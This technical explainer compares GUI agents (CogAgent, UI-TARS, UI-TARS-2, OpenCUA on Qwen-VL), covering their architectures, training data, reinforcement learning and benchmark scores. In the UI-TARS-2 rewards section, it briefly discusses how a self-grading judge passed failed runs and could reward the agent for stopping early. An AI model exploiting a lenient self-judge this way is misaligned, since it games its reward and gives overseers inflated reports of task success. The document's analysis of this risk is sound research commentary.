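CogAgent avoids most of this cost by processing two copies of each screenshot. The small copy, at 224 by 224, takes the same route as in CogVLM, the team's earlier model. A large encoder with 4.4 billion parameters turns it into 256 tokens, which join the text in a 7-billion-parameter language model. The large copy, at 1,120 by 1,120, goes through a much lighter encoder with 0.3 billion parameters. Its 6,400 outputs never join the language model's sequence. Instead, each of the language model's 32 layers has an extra operation, cross-attention, through which the tokens already in the sequence can draw on the sharp image. Leaving out a normalisation step, each layer computes:

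X′ = self-attention(X) + X

X″ = cross-attention(X′, H) + X′

Here X stands for the tokens of the small image and the text, and H for the features of the sharp image. The language model compares the tokens in X with the 6,400 features in H, but doesn't compare those features with one another. The saving comes from skipping those comparisons. The second line adds its result to X′, so the new branch supplements the existing model's calculations rather than replacing them.

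Hong and colleagues reasoned that a small image shows objects and layout well enough, so the sharp one is needed mainly for text. Models built for reading documents had managed with shorter lists of numbers per token than general ones, so the new branch could be narrow as well: 1,024 numbers per token in cross-attention, against 4,096 in the language model. With T text tokens, the cost of attention is then roughly proportional to:

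Sharp image fed in directly: (6400 + T)² × 4096

CogAgent: (256 + T) × 6400 × 1024 + (256 + T)² × 4096

For T = 512 these come to about 196 billion and 7.4 billion, a 26-fold reduction. Attention is only part of the model's computation, so the overall reduction is smaller. Hong and colleagues measured 12.6 trillion operations for one pass through CogAgent. The older CogVLM needed 29.1 trillion with images of 490 by 490 pixels, and more than ten times CogAgent's total at 1,120 by 1,120. Training time fell by less, from 6.4 seconds per step for CogVLM at 490 by 490 to 5.2 seconds for CogAgent.

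### Training data

The pre-training data had three parts. To teach reading, Hong and colleagues used 80 million images of rendered text in varied fonts, sizes, colours and angles, 18 million photographs containing text and 9 million samples from academic documents. To teach general visual grounding, they used 40 million captioned pictures in which phrases such as "a bride" were paired with a box around the object.

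For the third part, the team took screenshots of 400,000 web pages from Common Crawl, which SeeClick's developers also used, and recorded the code and position of every visible element. They turned these into 140 million question-and-answer pairs. In some, the model had to give the HTML for a marked area of the screenshot, and in others it had to give the position of an element from its HTML. CogAgent therefore learned from page code, although it was meant to work without it once trained. For the first third of pre-training, the team updated only the new high-resolution branch, which held 3.5 per cent of the model's parameters.

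The team then fine-tuned the model to carry out tasks. More than ten annotators collected over two thousand screenshots from phones and computers. For each, they listed buttons and clickable areas, wrote two questions about the content, and described how to carry out one operation, with boxes around the relevant elements. The team added recorded tasks from two public datasets, Mind2Web for websites and Android in the Wild for phones, and had GPT-4 turn them into written plans and actions. They gave GPT-4 the demonstrator's next steps and told it to pretend it had worked them out itself. The resulting plans fit the demonstrations but contain little of the searching and correcting an agent needs on an unfamiliar screen.

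Hong and colleagues also trained CogAgent to answer questions about photographs, charts and documents, and reported leading scores on nine tests of that kind. They call it a generalist for this reason, so it doesn't fit neatly among specialised models.

### Results on recorded screens

*Mind2Web* (Deng, Gu and colleagues, 2023) collected 2,350 tasks on 137 websites, averaging 7.3 actions each. A step counts as correct only if both the element and the operation match the demonstrator's. *Android in the Wild* (Rawles, Li and colleagues, 2023) recorded 715,142 episodes on emulated Android phones and scores each action in a similar way. The table gives the average share of steps that matched.

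| Model | Input | Mind2Web | Android in the Wild |
|---|---|---|---|
| CogAgent (18 billion parameters) | Screenshot | 58.2% | 76.9% |
| Auto-UI | Screenshot | – | 74.3% |
| LLaMA2-70B | Text | 54.4% | – |
| LLaMA2-7B | Text | 50.1% | 28.4% |
| GPT-4, with a few examples | Text | 30.9% | – |
| GPT-3.5, with a few examples | Text | 17.4% | 7.7% |

On Mind2Web, CogAgent beat Meta's LLaMA2-70B, a text model nearly four times its size that worked from cleaned page code. Hong and colleagues had trained both models on the Mind2Web tasks. They report leads of 11.6, 4.7 and 6.6 per cent on the three test sets, but these are relative gains, equivalent to 6.5, 2.4 and 3.7 percentage points.

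CogAgent did not rely on screenshots alone in this test, although the paper's abstract describes it as using only screenshots. According to the appendix, it chose the target from a list of candidates that a small ranking model had drawn up from the page's code. The text models had the same help, so the comparison between images and text is still reasonable, but the result does not show that CogAgent could find the right element without the list. The ranking model also limited the possible score, because its 50 candidates included the right element in only 85 to 89 per cent of steps.

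The gap on Android in the Wild is much wider, but it is weaker evidence that screenshots work better than text. The dataset contains no page code, so the text models received labels that software had detected on the screen. Rawles and colleagues had already trained a simple agent from scratch on the same kind of labels, and it averaged 73.1 per cent on their own split of the data, so text input alone can't explain LLaMA2-7B's 28.4 per cent. The scoring is also lenient about position. A tap counts if it lands within 14 per cent of the screen from the demonstrator's tap, or inside an enlarged box around the same element, so a model could score well and still miss most small buttons.

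### What the high-resolution branch added

Hong and colleagues tested the parts of the design with shorter training runs and a list of ten candidates, so these Mind2Web scores are lower than in the main experiment. DocVQA is a set of test questions about scanned documents.

| Image size in pixels | Pre-training data | DocVQA | Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|---|
| 224 | Captions and text | 28.6 | 34.6% |
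| 490 | Captions and text | 59.8 | 40.7% |
| 224 and 1,120 | Captions and text | 74.1 | 41.4% |
| 224 and 1,120 | All, including web pages | 76.4 | 54.2% |

(The paper also gives 57.6 for the second DocVQA score, apparently from a model trained on captions alone.)

The new branch clearly improved reading, scoring 14.3 points higher on documents than a plain 490-pixel model while using less than half the computation. It also made the model better at choosing actions, raising the 224-pixel model's score on Mind2Web by 6.8 points, but the plain 490-pixel model scored only 0.7 points lower. Web pages and grounding data added another 12.8 points, nearly twice the branch's gain. Mind2Web may understate the value of sharp images, since a model choosing among ten candidates has less need to make out tiny icons.

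### Correct steps and finished tasks

Both datasets test one recorded screen at a time. Mind2Web supplies the correct earlier actions at each step, so a model never has to recover from its own mistakes. On familiar websites, Deng and colleagues' best model got 52.0 per cent of steps right, but it got every step right in only 5.2 per cent of tasks.

Recorded tests can also understate an agent's ability. When Hong and colleagues checked a sample of CogAgent's mismatches on Android in the Wild, 42 per cent were valid alternatives, such as searching through Google's app instead of the search bar. Rawles and colleagues compared automatic scores with human judgements of their own agent and found that the share of matching steps correlated with true success, while the share of fully matching episodes understated it.

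*DigiRL* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) provides the missing comparison by running CogAgent on live Android emulators with 96 test instructions from each of two parts of the dataset. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro judged whether CogAgent had completed each task.

| Part of Android in the Wild | Recorded steps matched | Live tasks finished |
|---|---|---|
| General | 65.4% | 25.0% |
| Web Shopping | 71.7% | 38.5% |

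CogAgent finished far fewer tasks than its step scores might suggest, though more than GPT-4V, which stayed below 18 per cent. The General episodes average about nine screens. If each step independently had a 65.4 per cent chance of matching, and any mismatch ruined the task, CogAgent would have completed only 2 per cent of tasks. It did much better than that, so many mismatches must have been harmless. Step scores are therefore a poor guide to how many tasks an agent will finish.

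CogAgent probably failed some tasks because websites had changed since the recordings. But Bai and colleagues found that the main weakness of agents trained on demonstrations was that they could not recover from their own errors. One agent opened voice input by accident and stayed there until it ran out of steps. A 1.3-billion-parameter model that learned from its own live attempts completed 71.9 and 67.2 per cent of the tasks in the same two sets.

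CogAgent did worse still on desktop software. Working from screenshots, it completed 1.1 per cent of OSWorld's tasks (about four), a fifth of GPT-4V's score. *Grounding Computer Use Agents on Human Demonstrations* (2025) lists its accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro as 7.7 per cent overall, 12.0 per cent on text targets and 0.8 per cent on icons. Hong and colleagues had acknowledged that the model's coordinates were imprecise and that it could not take more than one image.

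### The 2024 version and after

In December 2024 the team released CogAgent-9B-20241220, which keeps little of the original architecture. It is based on GLM-4V-9B, a general vision-language model in Chinese and English, and is used in Zhipu AI's GLM-PC product, according to the company's *CogAgent* page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. *CogVLM2* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes how the base model handles images. One large encoder processes the picture at 1,120 by 1,120 pixels, and a further layer merges each two-by-two square of patches into one token. The resulting 1,600 tokens go straight into the language model, with no small copy of the image and no cross-attention.

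By the formula above, 1,600 image tokens and 512 text tokens need about two and a half times as much attention computation as the first CogAgent, but less than a tenth as much as 6,400 image tokens. The team found that merging patches caused almost no loss of quality. It also found that a large encoder was critical for recognising Chinese characters, which is evidence against the earlier idea that a light encoder is enough for text.

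The new version still receives only the current screenshot, with the earlier actions as text. It replies with a sentence describing the next action and a command that includes a box around the target. On request, it also labels the action as sensitive or ordinary. In notes reproduced by the software catalogue Ecosyste.ms, the developers rank it first on ScreenSpot among the models compared. On OSWorld, they rank it slightly behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet and behind GPT-4o with a separate clicking module.

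Later base models also dropped the fixed square input. A fixed size forces developers to crop, pad or stretch screenshots, which *HyMobileAgent* says distorts layouts and makes icons harder to locate accurately. Its own base model takes images of any shape up to 4K resolution. With flexible input, the number of tokens depends on the size of the screenshot. *VTCBench* (2025) gives the formula for Zhipu AI's GLM-4.1V, which Qwen2.5-VL shares, as height × width ÷ (14 × 14 × 4). A screenshot of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels therefore takes about 2,600 tokens, ten times as many as CogAgent's small image. Developers came to accept the extra tokens instead of building a separate path for large images.

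CogAgent's approach to data and its interface outlasted its two-encoder design. Web pages with known element positions became standard training material, and the CogVLM2 paper describes a larger collection with 12 million entries in English and Chinese. Models still write positions as text, and *HyMobileAgent*, like CogAgent, discards old screenshots and keeps a written history of steps. Zhipu AI moved towards general models, and the AI Agent Index, a catalogue hosted by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, lists GLM-4.5 and GLM-4.5V as the basis of the company's later agent, AutoGLM.

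## UI-TARS and UI-TARS-2: one model trained to see, reason and act

CogAgent learned from correct demonstrations, which give a model little practice in recovering from its own mistakes. In January 2025, ByteDance and Tsinghua University released UI-TARS, a single model that takes screenshots as input and outputs actions. It learned partly from its own failed attempts. ByteDance released UI-TARS-2 in September 2025, which used reinforcement learning much more.

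### The case for one trained model

Qin and colleagues base their case for a native model on how it can improve after a failure. A framework's developers patch its prompts or rules, whereas a native model can be trained on new trajectories, and the same update can improve how it reads the screen, plans and clicks. The model also uses one set of parameters for phones, websites and desktops, so what it learns about date pickers in an Android app may help on a travel website.

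The UI-TARS paper also acknowledges that native models of the time often fell short in practice, which it attributes partly to a lack of data. The public datasets the team gathered contained 18.4 million screen elements with known positions but only about 151,000 recorded tasks. About 145,000 of those tasks came from phones, 6,400 from websites and none from desktop software. The team therefore had annotators record tasks on PCs. These recordings averaged 14.9 steps, compared with 7.1 for the public web tasks. The paper does not disclose how many PC tasks were recorded.

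### Reading the screen and acting on it

UI-TARS started from Alibaba's open Qwen2-VL, in versions with 2, 7 and 72 billion parameters. Qin and colleagues continued its training on about 50 billion tokens. They chose the same base model as two rival projects, Aguvis and OS-Atlas, to make comparisons fairer.

The model learned to read a screen from the first part of the data. Software crawled websites, apps and operating systems, people explored the deeper pages, and parsing tools recorded each element's type, text and position. The team turned these records into five kinds of exercise. In element description, the model lists the elements on the screen and gives each one's type, look, position and function. It might describe the "Do not track" switch, for example, as a small grey toggle to the right of its label that turns on a privacy preference. In dense captioning, the model describes the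 whole layout. In state transition captioning, it compares two consecutive screenshots and describes what changed and whether a click or keystroke probably caused it. Some pairs show only an animation or a page refresh, so the model also learns to recognise changes that no action caused. In the other two exercises, the model answers questions about the screen and does set-of-marks tasks, such as describing an element that has a marker drawn on it.

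State transition captioning is probably the most useful of these for an agent, which needs to detect whether its last click worked in order to decide whether to try something else. Agent S3 later used a separate model call after each action for a similar purpose.

The team merged equivalent actions from different devices, so a click on Windows and a tap on a phone both became Click(x, y). Dragging, scrolling, typing, waiting, finishing and calling the user are also common to all devices. Desktops add hotkeys, double clicks and right clicks, and phones add long presses and the "back" and "home" buttons. Merging the actions let the model learn some desktop skills from the 145,000 phone recordings. For grounding, the model learned to predict the normalised coordinates of an element's centre from its description.

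To teach the model how people use software, Qin and colleagues also gathered tutorials from two large public collections of web pages with text and images. Tutorials can supply facts that a screenshot can't, such as which submenu contains a setting. A small classifier trained on hand-picked tutorials made a first selection, and a language model removed the false positives. The team repeated both steps several times, deleted duplicates and advertisements, and had a language model rewrite the text. About 6 million tutorials remained, with an average of 510 text tokens and 3.3 images each, or about 3 billion text tokens in total.

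### Two ways to write down a thought

UI-TARS writes a thought before each action, but recordings of clicks don't include the reasons behind them, so the team used two methods to add thoughts to the recordings.

The first method comes from earlier work called ActRe. A vision-language model receives the task, the steps so far, the current screenshot and the action that the person took next, and writes a thought to go with that action. The prompt encourages five kinds of reasoning: splitting a task into parts, keeping the goal in view, noticing when a part is complete, trying things out, and reflecting on errors. Hong and colleagues did something similar for CogAgent when they showed GPT-4 the demonstrator's next steps.

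The problem is that the model writing the thought already knows which action the person took. If the person on Chrome's privacy page clicked "Third-party cookies", the model can write "The Do Not Track switch is under third-party cookies, so I will open that", although nothing on the screen shows this. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that such a thought may match the action only superficially. A model trained on such thoughts learns to sound certain when it should be searching.

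The second method, thought bootstrapping, hides the answer. An early version of UI-TARS receives the same history and screenshot and generates several pairs of a thought and an action:

(t̂₁, â₁), (t̂₂, â₂), …, (t̂ₖ, âₖ)

The software keeps a thought t̂ᵢ only if its action âᵢ matches the recorded one. On the privacy page, one thought might lead to "Security", while another, that cookies and tracking belong together, might lead to "Third-party cookies". The software keeps only the second because "Third-party cookies" is the recorded choice.

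These thoughts are better evidence of reasoning because the model wrote them before the action, with only the information it will have in use. A thought written to fit a known action cannot have helped to choose it. But the filter still keeps some empty thoughts, because on a page with one obvious button, almost any thought will lead to the right click. The method also works only for steps that the early model can sometimes get right, so the hardest steps are left with thoughts written to fit a known action. A stricter test would replace one thought with another and check whether the action changed.

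ByteDance later found evidence against the first method. In a pilot study described in the *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025), adding reasoning to recorded actions afterwards "proved ineffective" because the annotators' original thinking was nearly impossible to reconstruct. The team then had people think aloud as they worked, with recording software on their own computers. Experts demonstrated complex tasks, and novices worked through unfamiliar ones by trial and error and web searches. Speech recognition turned the audio into text, and a language model tidied it. The tidied text may differ slightly from what people were thinking, but the novices' recordings show them actually searching for a solution, which most demonstrations don't.

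### Run, filter, retrain

UI-TARS itself then generated more training data by attempting tasks on hundreds of virtual PCs. Simple rules removed runs with obvious faults, such as repeated clicks that changed nothing, and a vision-language model scored the rest and discarded the weak ones. People checked some of the remaining runs. If a run went wrong partway through, they kept only the steps before the error. The team retrained the model on the remaining data, had annotators revise and extend the tasks, and repeated the process with the new model.

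Filtering alone produces clean runs, and a model trained only on those doesn't learn what to do after a mistake. Hu and colleagues cite a theoretical result that if an imitator errs at each step with a small probability ε, the expected number of errors over H steps grows in proportion to Hε. But an early error can leave the agent on unfamiliar screens for the rest of the task, so the worst-case total loss grows in proportion to H²ε, and doubling the length of the task can quadruple it.

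Qin and colleagues' remedy, reflection tuning, trains the model on corrections of its mistakes. Suppose the model means to bookmark a web page but clicks the button that closes it. An annotator marks the error and writes two corrections. The first, error correction, teaches the model to avoid the mistake by replacing the wrong step with the right thought and action, clicking the bookmark button. The second, post-reflection, teaches the model to recover. It leaves the mistake in place and adds a next step in which the model acknowledges the error and reopens the page before trying the bookmark button again.

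In supervised training, the model learned to produce only the corrected steps, although the mistaken click stayed in the history of a post-reflection example.

### Preferring the corrected action

Supervised training on corrections raises the probability of good actions but doesn't directly push down the bad ones. For that the team used direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a model on pairs of a better and a worse answer. Its loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is:

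Loss = −average of log σ( β log[π(a′|s) ÷ π₀(a′|s)] − β log[π(a|s) ÷ π₀(a|s)] )

Here s is the instruction and everything that has happened so far, a is the mistaken action, and a′ is the corrected one. π(a|s) is the probability that the model in training gives to an action, and π₀(a|s) is the probability given by a frozen copy saved after supervised training. The first fraction measures how much more likely the corrected action has become, and the second does the same for the mistake. The function σ converts the difference to a number between 0 and 1, which can be read as the probability that the model prefers the correction. The minus sign and the logarithm make the loss small when that probability is near 1.

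At the start, both fractions equal 1, so the difference is 0. σ(0) is 0.5, and the loss is about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the bookmark button from 0.2 to 0.4 and halves that of the close button from 0.5 to 0.25, the difference becomes log 2 − log 0.5 = log 4, with β set to 1 for simple arithmetic. σ(log 4) is 0.8, so the loss falls to about 0.22. A larger β makes the loss level off after smaller changes, which keeps the model closer to the frozen copy.

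The loss depends only on the gap between the two fractions, so it can also fall when both actions become less likely, as long as the likelihood of the mistake drops more.

Hu and colleagues classify DPO as an offline method because the model learns from pairs collected in advance, without trying anything new during the update. In UI-TARS, it helped the large model more than the small one. On OSWorld with 15 steps, DPO raised the 72-billion-parameter version's score from 18.8 to 22.7 per cent, or about 14 more tasks, and the 7-billion version's from 17.7 to 18.7 per cent. The team reported results for the DPO version only on OSWorld and used the supervised version for every other test.

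### Results and official re-runs

The paper mainly compared its model with the version of Claude that Anthropic released for computer use in 2024. The official re-run results come from Yutori's copy of the OSWorld-Verified leaderboard.

| Model | Source | 15 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-72B | UI-TARS paper | 22.7% | 24.6% | – |
| Claude, 2024 version | UI-TARS paper | 14.9% | 22.0% | – |
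| UI-TARS-72B | Official | 24.0% | 25.8% | 27.1% |
| OpenAI's computer-use model | Official | 26.0% | 31.3% | 30.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Official | 27.1% | 35.8% | 35.6% |

In the paper, UI-TARS did as well in 15 steps as Claude did in 50. It also beat every framework listed, the best of which was GPT-4o with Aguvis-72B at 17.0 per cent. The official runs support the reported scores, with results slightly above the paper's. By the time of those runs, however, newer general models and frameworks built around o3 had passed UI-TARS. Going from 15 to 50 steps raised UI-TARS's score by 1.8 points and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's by 8.7, which suggests that UI-TARS often failed for reasons that more steps could not fix, despite its training in recovering from errors.

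The training clearly made a large difference. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a later general model from the same family as UI-TARS's base model, officially scored 4.4 per cent with 15 steps.

One scoring rule complicates the comparison with Claude. Of OSWorld's 369 tasks, 30 are impossible, and UI-TARS has no FAIL action for them. Qin and colleagues instead counted a run as declaring the task impossible if the model called the user or had not finished when it stopped. Under this rule, an agent that never finished anything would score 8.1 per cent. UI-TARS gained less than that because it finished many tasks, but the rule could still explain part of its 7.8-point lead at 15 steps if Anthropic scored Claude more strictly. The official runs don't resolve this, because the developers' agent code may contain the same rule.

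UI-TARS-72B completed 54 of the 116 tasks in AndroidWorld (46.6 per cent), while GPT-4o, given screenshots with numbered marks, completed 40 (34.5 per cent). The best framework, which paired GPT-4o with a grounding model named Aria-UI, had completed 52 (44.8 per cent). The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* later lists the first UI-TARS model at 44.6 per cent without explaining the change. If the lower figure is right, UI-TARS did no better than that framework on this benchmark.

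### Recorded tests and live ones

The two larger versions of UI-TARS scored almost the same on recorded tasks. On AndroidControl, when the model had to plan for itself, the 7-billion-parameter version matched 72.5 per cent of the recorded steps and the 72-billion version matched 74.7 per cent. On AndroidWorld, which is a live test, the smaller version scored 33.0 per cent and the larger 46.6 per cent. Qin and colleagues conclude that recorded tests may not measure much of what a larger model adds. This agrees with CogAgent's results, where step scores poorly predicted how many tasks the model finished.

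Some of the paper's results for rival models also deserve caution. Claude scored 0.0 per cent for grounding on both AndroidControl and GUI Odyssey, another set of recorded phone tasks, and Qin and colleagues infer that its skill had not carried over from the web to phones. But in the same paper Claude scored 83.0 per cent on ScreenSpot, which includes phone screenshots. A model that hits most targets in one test is unlikely to miss every target in another, so a mismatch in coordinates or answer format seems a likelier cause.

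### Fast and deliberate answers

The training data included each recording both with and without thoughts, so a prompt could make UI-TARS either act immediately or think first. Qin and colleagues call these modes System 1 and System 2, terms borrowed from psychology. Hu and colleagues use "System 2" only as an analogy and say that it is not evidence of human-like reasoning.

The comparison used the 7-billion-parameter model on Mind2Web, AndroidControl and GUI Odyssey, all of which had supplied training data. With one answer per step, thinking first did slightly worse, which Qin and colleagues attribute to thoughts that included objects not on the screen or wrong conclusions. With 16 or 64 answers per step, thinking first did clearly better, but a step apparently counted as correct if any of the answers was right. This shows that thoughts make the model's answers more varied, but an agent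 in use would still have to pick the right one.

On AndroidWorld, when limited to a single answer, both the 7- and 72-billion-parameter models did clearly better if they reasoned before acting. Qin and colleagues attribute this to unfamiliarity, since none of the training data came from AndroidWorld. They may be right, but AndroidWorld also differs from the recorded tests in being live. In a live task, the model's earlier thoughts stay in its input as notes, and it can record that its last click failed. In a recorded test, the history is always correct, so there are no mistakes to recover from. Testing the models with and without reasoning on live tasks in familiar apps would separate the two explanations.

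### UI-TARS-1.5

In April 2025 ByteDance's research division announced UI-TARS-1.5 as a preview of the next version (ByteDance Seed, 2025). The main change was to add reinforcement learning. Accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro rose to 61.6 per cent, from 38.1 per cent for the first UI-TARS. The team also tested the model in Minecraft and on 14 browser games, with up to 1,000 steps per game, because it believed games require reasoning but little specialist knowledge.

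UI-TARS-1.5 scored 42.5 per cent on OSWorld with 100 steps, according to the developers' notes on FriendliAI's *UI TARS 1.5 7B* page. That score belongs to a different version from the downloadable 7-billion-parameter model on the page. The downloadable model's official score is 27.4 per cent with the same number of steps, about the same as the first UI-TARS-72B, which has ten times as many parameters.

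### The data cycle of UI-TARS-2

UI-TARS-2 has a new base model, ByteDance's own Seed-thinking-1.6. This mixture-of-experts model uses only 23 billion of its 230 billion parameters for any given token. UI-TARS-2 keeps recent steps in full and older ones as summaries, whereas the first UI-TARS kept every old thought.

The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* describes a repeated cycle of three training stages. Continual pre-training supplies broad knowledge from tutorials, videos and recordings. Supervised fine-tuning uses a smaller set of good trajectories, and reinforcement learning comes last. The resulting model then attempts new tasks. Trajectories that pass a quality check join the fine-tuning data for the next round, and the rest join the pre-training data, where they make up a small part of the mixture. As the model improves, a larger share of its trajectories passes the check.

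Human annotators also contribute to this cycle. In the first UI-TARS, they corrected failed runs, while for UI-TARS-2 they work during live runs. At each step, the current model proposes thoughts and actions, and the annotator accepts one or writes a better one. The environment responds at once, so the next decision starts from a state that the model's own behaviour helped create. The corrections therefore cover situations the model will meet, and the team regularly updates the model and the tasks to keep the corrections focused on current weaknesses.

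### Tasks and rewards

Reinforcement learning needs tasks whose results can be checked, and the team built three main kinds. In the first, the model answers difficult questions by browsing the web, using only screenshots. To create the questions, software takes facts from Wikipedia, removes the most revealing ones and has a language model make the rest vaguer. One question asks which record label signed an unnamed band, described by its founders' home towns and a guitarist's departure. The second kind covers ordinary operations on 690 websites, and the third consists of browser games.

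Only the games have a program that checks the result. For browsing questions, a language model compares the answer with the correct one. The website tasks have no reference answer, so UI-TARS-2 judges the attempts itself, using the full text of the run and the last five screenshots.

A model that marks its own work may reward the misunderstandings that caused its errors. The team tested the judge on 300 human-labelled runs, and it achieved an F1 score of 83.8, which combines the share of its passes that were correct with the share of real successes it found. Its most common error was passing failed runs. The team inspected rewards by hand and found no substantial sign that the model had learned to exploit this. They suggest that a failed run still contains many correct steps, so rewarding it does more good than harm. This is plausible for runs that fail near the end, but passing failed runs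 also means that the model sometimes gets a reward for stopping too early.

### Keeping long training stable

A long run may end in a single reward of 0 or 1, and the training method has to work out which of its many steps deserve the credit. The team used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard method that adds a second network, the value model. Partway through a run, the value model estimates the eventual reward. An action has a positive advantage A if things turn out better than that estimate and a negative one if they turn out worse. Training then raises:

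average of min( r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε_low, 1 + ε_high) × A )

Here r is the new probability of an output divided by its old probability. The clip keeps r between two limits, so one lucky run can't change the model too much.

The team made four changes to make this work on long tasks:

- At first, the value model's estimates often moved in the opposite direction from the rewards. The team now trains it to convergence on runs from a fixed model before the main training begins. This gave consistently higher rewards.
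- The advantage depends on a setting λ, which controls how far ahead the calculation looks before it relies on the value model's estimates. UI-TARS-2 uses one λ for the agent and another for the value model, so that a reward at the end doesn't fade from the value estimates of a long run.
- The agent's λ grows with the length l of the sequence, as λ = 1 − 1/(0.05 × l). At 2,000 tokens this gives 0.99 and at 20,000 tokens 0.999. The calculation then looks ahead about 100 and 1,000 tokens, or 5 per cent of the length in both cases.
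- The upper limit on r is looser than the lower one. With an upper limit of 0.2, an action with a 1 per cent chance could rise only to 1.2 per cent in one update. A looser limit lets rare but useful actions spread faster.

In early tests, PPO gave higher and steadier rewards than GRPO, the group-comparison method that GTA1 uses for single clicks. GRPO needs no value model, but in its usual form it gives every step of a run the same credit, which matters far more in a run of fifty clicks than for a single click.

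Thousands of virtual machines run tasks in parallel, and a few tasks take far longer than the rest. The system updates the model once enough runs have finished and lets the others continue, so that slow runs don't delay training.

During training, the model's reasoning on computer tasks became shorter, and it needed fewer steps for the website tasks. Reinforcement learning on mathematics often makes reasoning longer. The team argues that an agent makes progress mainly by acting and looking at the result, so long reasoning doesn't help once the agent can predict the right click.

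### Files, a terminal and merged models

The first UI-TARS could only operate the screen. UI-TARS-2 can also use a terminal and other tools in the same environment, so it can download a file in the browser and process it with a command. This helps most with research. On BrowseComp, a set of questions that need long web searches, the model scored 7.0 per cent through the screen alone and 29.6 per cent with tools. On the Chinese version, it scored 32.1 and 50.5 per cent. In a separate experiment, a model trained both with and without tools beat one trained only on the screen, even when neither could use tools. It had seen half as many screen tasks as the other model.

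Websites, games and terminals differ so much that joint training on all of them was unstable and expensive. The team therefore took one fine-tuned model, gave copies of it separate reinforcement learning for each field, and averaged the parameters:

θ(merged) = α₁θ₁ + α₂θ₂ + … + αₖθₖ, where the weights α add up to 1

If a parameter is 0.30 in the browsing version and 0.50 in the games version, averaging them with equal weights gives 0.40. Averaging unrelated networks would produce nonsense, but it can work here because all the copies start from the same point, and earlier research had found that models with parameters between those of two such copies usually perform well too. According to the report, the merged model comes close to the best specialised version in each field. Its results tables have no separate rows for those versions, so it is unclear how much performance is lost by merging.

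### How UI-TARS-2 compares

The "supervised only" column gives UI-TARS-2's scores in its last round of training, before reinforcement learning. Online-Mind2Web has 300 tasks on 136 live websites.

| Test | UI-TARS-1.5 | UI-TARS-2, supervised only | UI-TARS-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 42.5% | 43.0% | 47.5% |
| Windows Agent Arena | 42.1% | – | 50.6% |
| AndroidWorld | 64.2% | 64.6% | 73.3% |
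| Online-Mind2Web | 75.8% | 83.7% | 88.2% |

On OSWorld and AndroidWorld, the supervised model was hardly better than UI-TARS-1.5, and reinforcement learning supplied nearly all of the improvement. Most of the computer tasks in that training took place in a browser, so the skill carried over to desktop programs and phones. But the supervised model already completed 43.0 per cent of OSWorld's tasks, partly because of human demonstrations and corrections. XLANG, the group behind OSWorld, wrote in 2025 that the leading models succeeded primarily because of large amounts of human trajectory data. The results for UI-TARS-2 fit that view, with reinforcement learning adding a smaller amount. The effects of human data and reinforcement learning are hard to separate, though, because the supervised data also included successful runs by earlier models that had been through reinforcement learning.

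The gains in games were larger but less even. On a scale where human players score 100, reinforcement learning raised UI-TARS-2's average across 15 games from 44.3 to 59.8, though its scores fell slightly in a few, including 2048. OpenAI's computer-use model averaged 24.7 and Claude 21.6, but UI-TARS-2 had trained on these games and, as far as is publicly known, the other two had not.

UI-TARS-2 took 4.0 seconds on average for each round of looking, thinking and acting. Storing the model's numbers with less precision cut this to 2.5 seconds but lowered its OSWorld score from 47.5 to 44.4 per cent.

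UI-TARS-2 scored 53.1 per cent in the official OSWorld-Verified run in October 2025, with 100 steps and no code actions. This is 5.6 points higher than the score in the UI-TARS-2 report. Repairs to the benchmark probably explain only some of the difference, since the first UI-TARS scored little more than a point higher than in its own paper. The step budget or a newer version of the model may explain the rest.

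With that score, UI-TARS-2 matched GTA1 and o3 without a separate planner or code, which supports the single-model approach. But it was already almost ten points behind Claude Sonnet 4.5, and by August 2026 Claude Fable 5 had extended the general models' lead over it to 33 points. Holo3-35B-A3B, a specialised model from H Company with far fewer parameters than UI-TARS-2, reached 80.4 per cent in April 2026.

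ByteDance's next entry on the leaderboard was a general model, Seed-1.8, which scored 61.9 per cent in December 2025. The *Seed1.8 Model Card* (2026) names Yujia Qin and Yining Ye, who are listed first and second on the UI-TARS paper, among the contributors.

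## Qwen-VL as a base for others: the OpenCUA experiment

SeeClick, Jedi and the first UI-TARS all started from a model in Alibaba's Qwen-VL family. Many smaller projects make the same choice, including *Spatio-Temporal Token Pruning for Efficient High-Resolution GUI Agents* (2026), which works with both Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL. When developers keep their training data private, outsiders can't tell how much of an agent's skill came from Qwen and how much from the later training. This is easier to study with OpenCUA, a 2025 project from XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong and several partners, because its recording software, code, models and much of its data are public.

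### What developers get from Qwen-VL

Alibaba releases the parameters of its Qwen-VL models, so anyone can download them and continue the training. OpenAI and Anthropic do not release the parameters of GPT-4o or Claude. *Qwen2-VL* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) presents versions with 2, 8 and 72 billion parameters, so a university group can try an idea on a small model before paying to train a large one.

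Qwen2-VL also accepts images of any shape. Older image encoders stored one position code for each place in a fixed grid of patches, so a patch outside the grid had no code. Qwen2-VL calculates the code from the patch's row and column, which can be as high as the screenshot requires. Qwen2.5-VL reduced the computation for large screenshots by limiting most comparisons between patches to windows of 8 by 8. A screen of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels has about 10,600 patches. In 28 of its 32 layers, the encoder compares each patch with at most 64 patches instead of all 10,600. Qwen3-VL uses larger patches, and by the formula in *VTCBench* the same screen takes about 2,000 tokens, down from 2,600.

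The models write positions as ordinary text, so a developer can teach clicking in the same way as any other answer. The coordinate scale has changed twice. Qwen2-VL used a scale from 0 to 1,000. Qwen2.5-VL switched to the actual pixels of the input image, because its developers thought relative coordinates hid the true size of objects. Qwen3-VL returned to the 0-to-1,000 scale, which its developers consider more robust across screen sizes. The coordinates of the "Do not track" switch therefore went from (750, 250) to (1440, 270) and back. *CUA-Lite* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) handles such differences with a separate harness for each of 14 model families, used for both training and testing.

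### Alibaba's own computer-use training

Qwen2-VL's computer use began with phones. In the paper's example, the model can call actions such as "Tap" and "Home" and has to find a pizza restaurant in a map app. On recorded Android tasks, the 72-billion-parameter version matched 72.1 per cent of actions exactly, compared with 35.3 per cent for GPT-4o.

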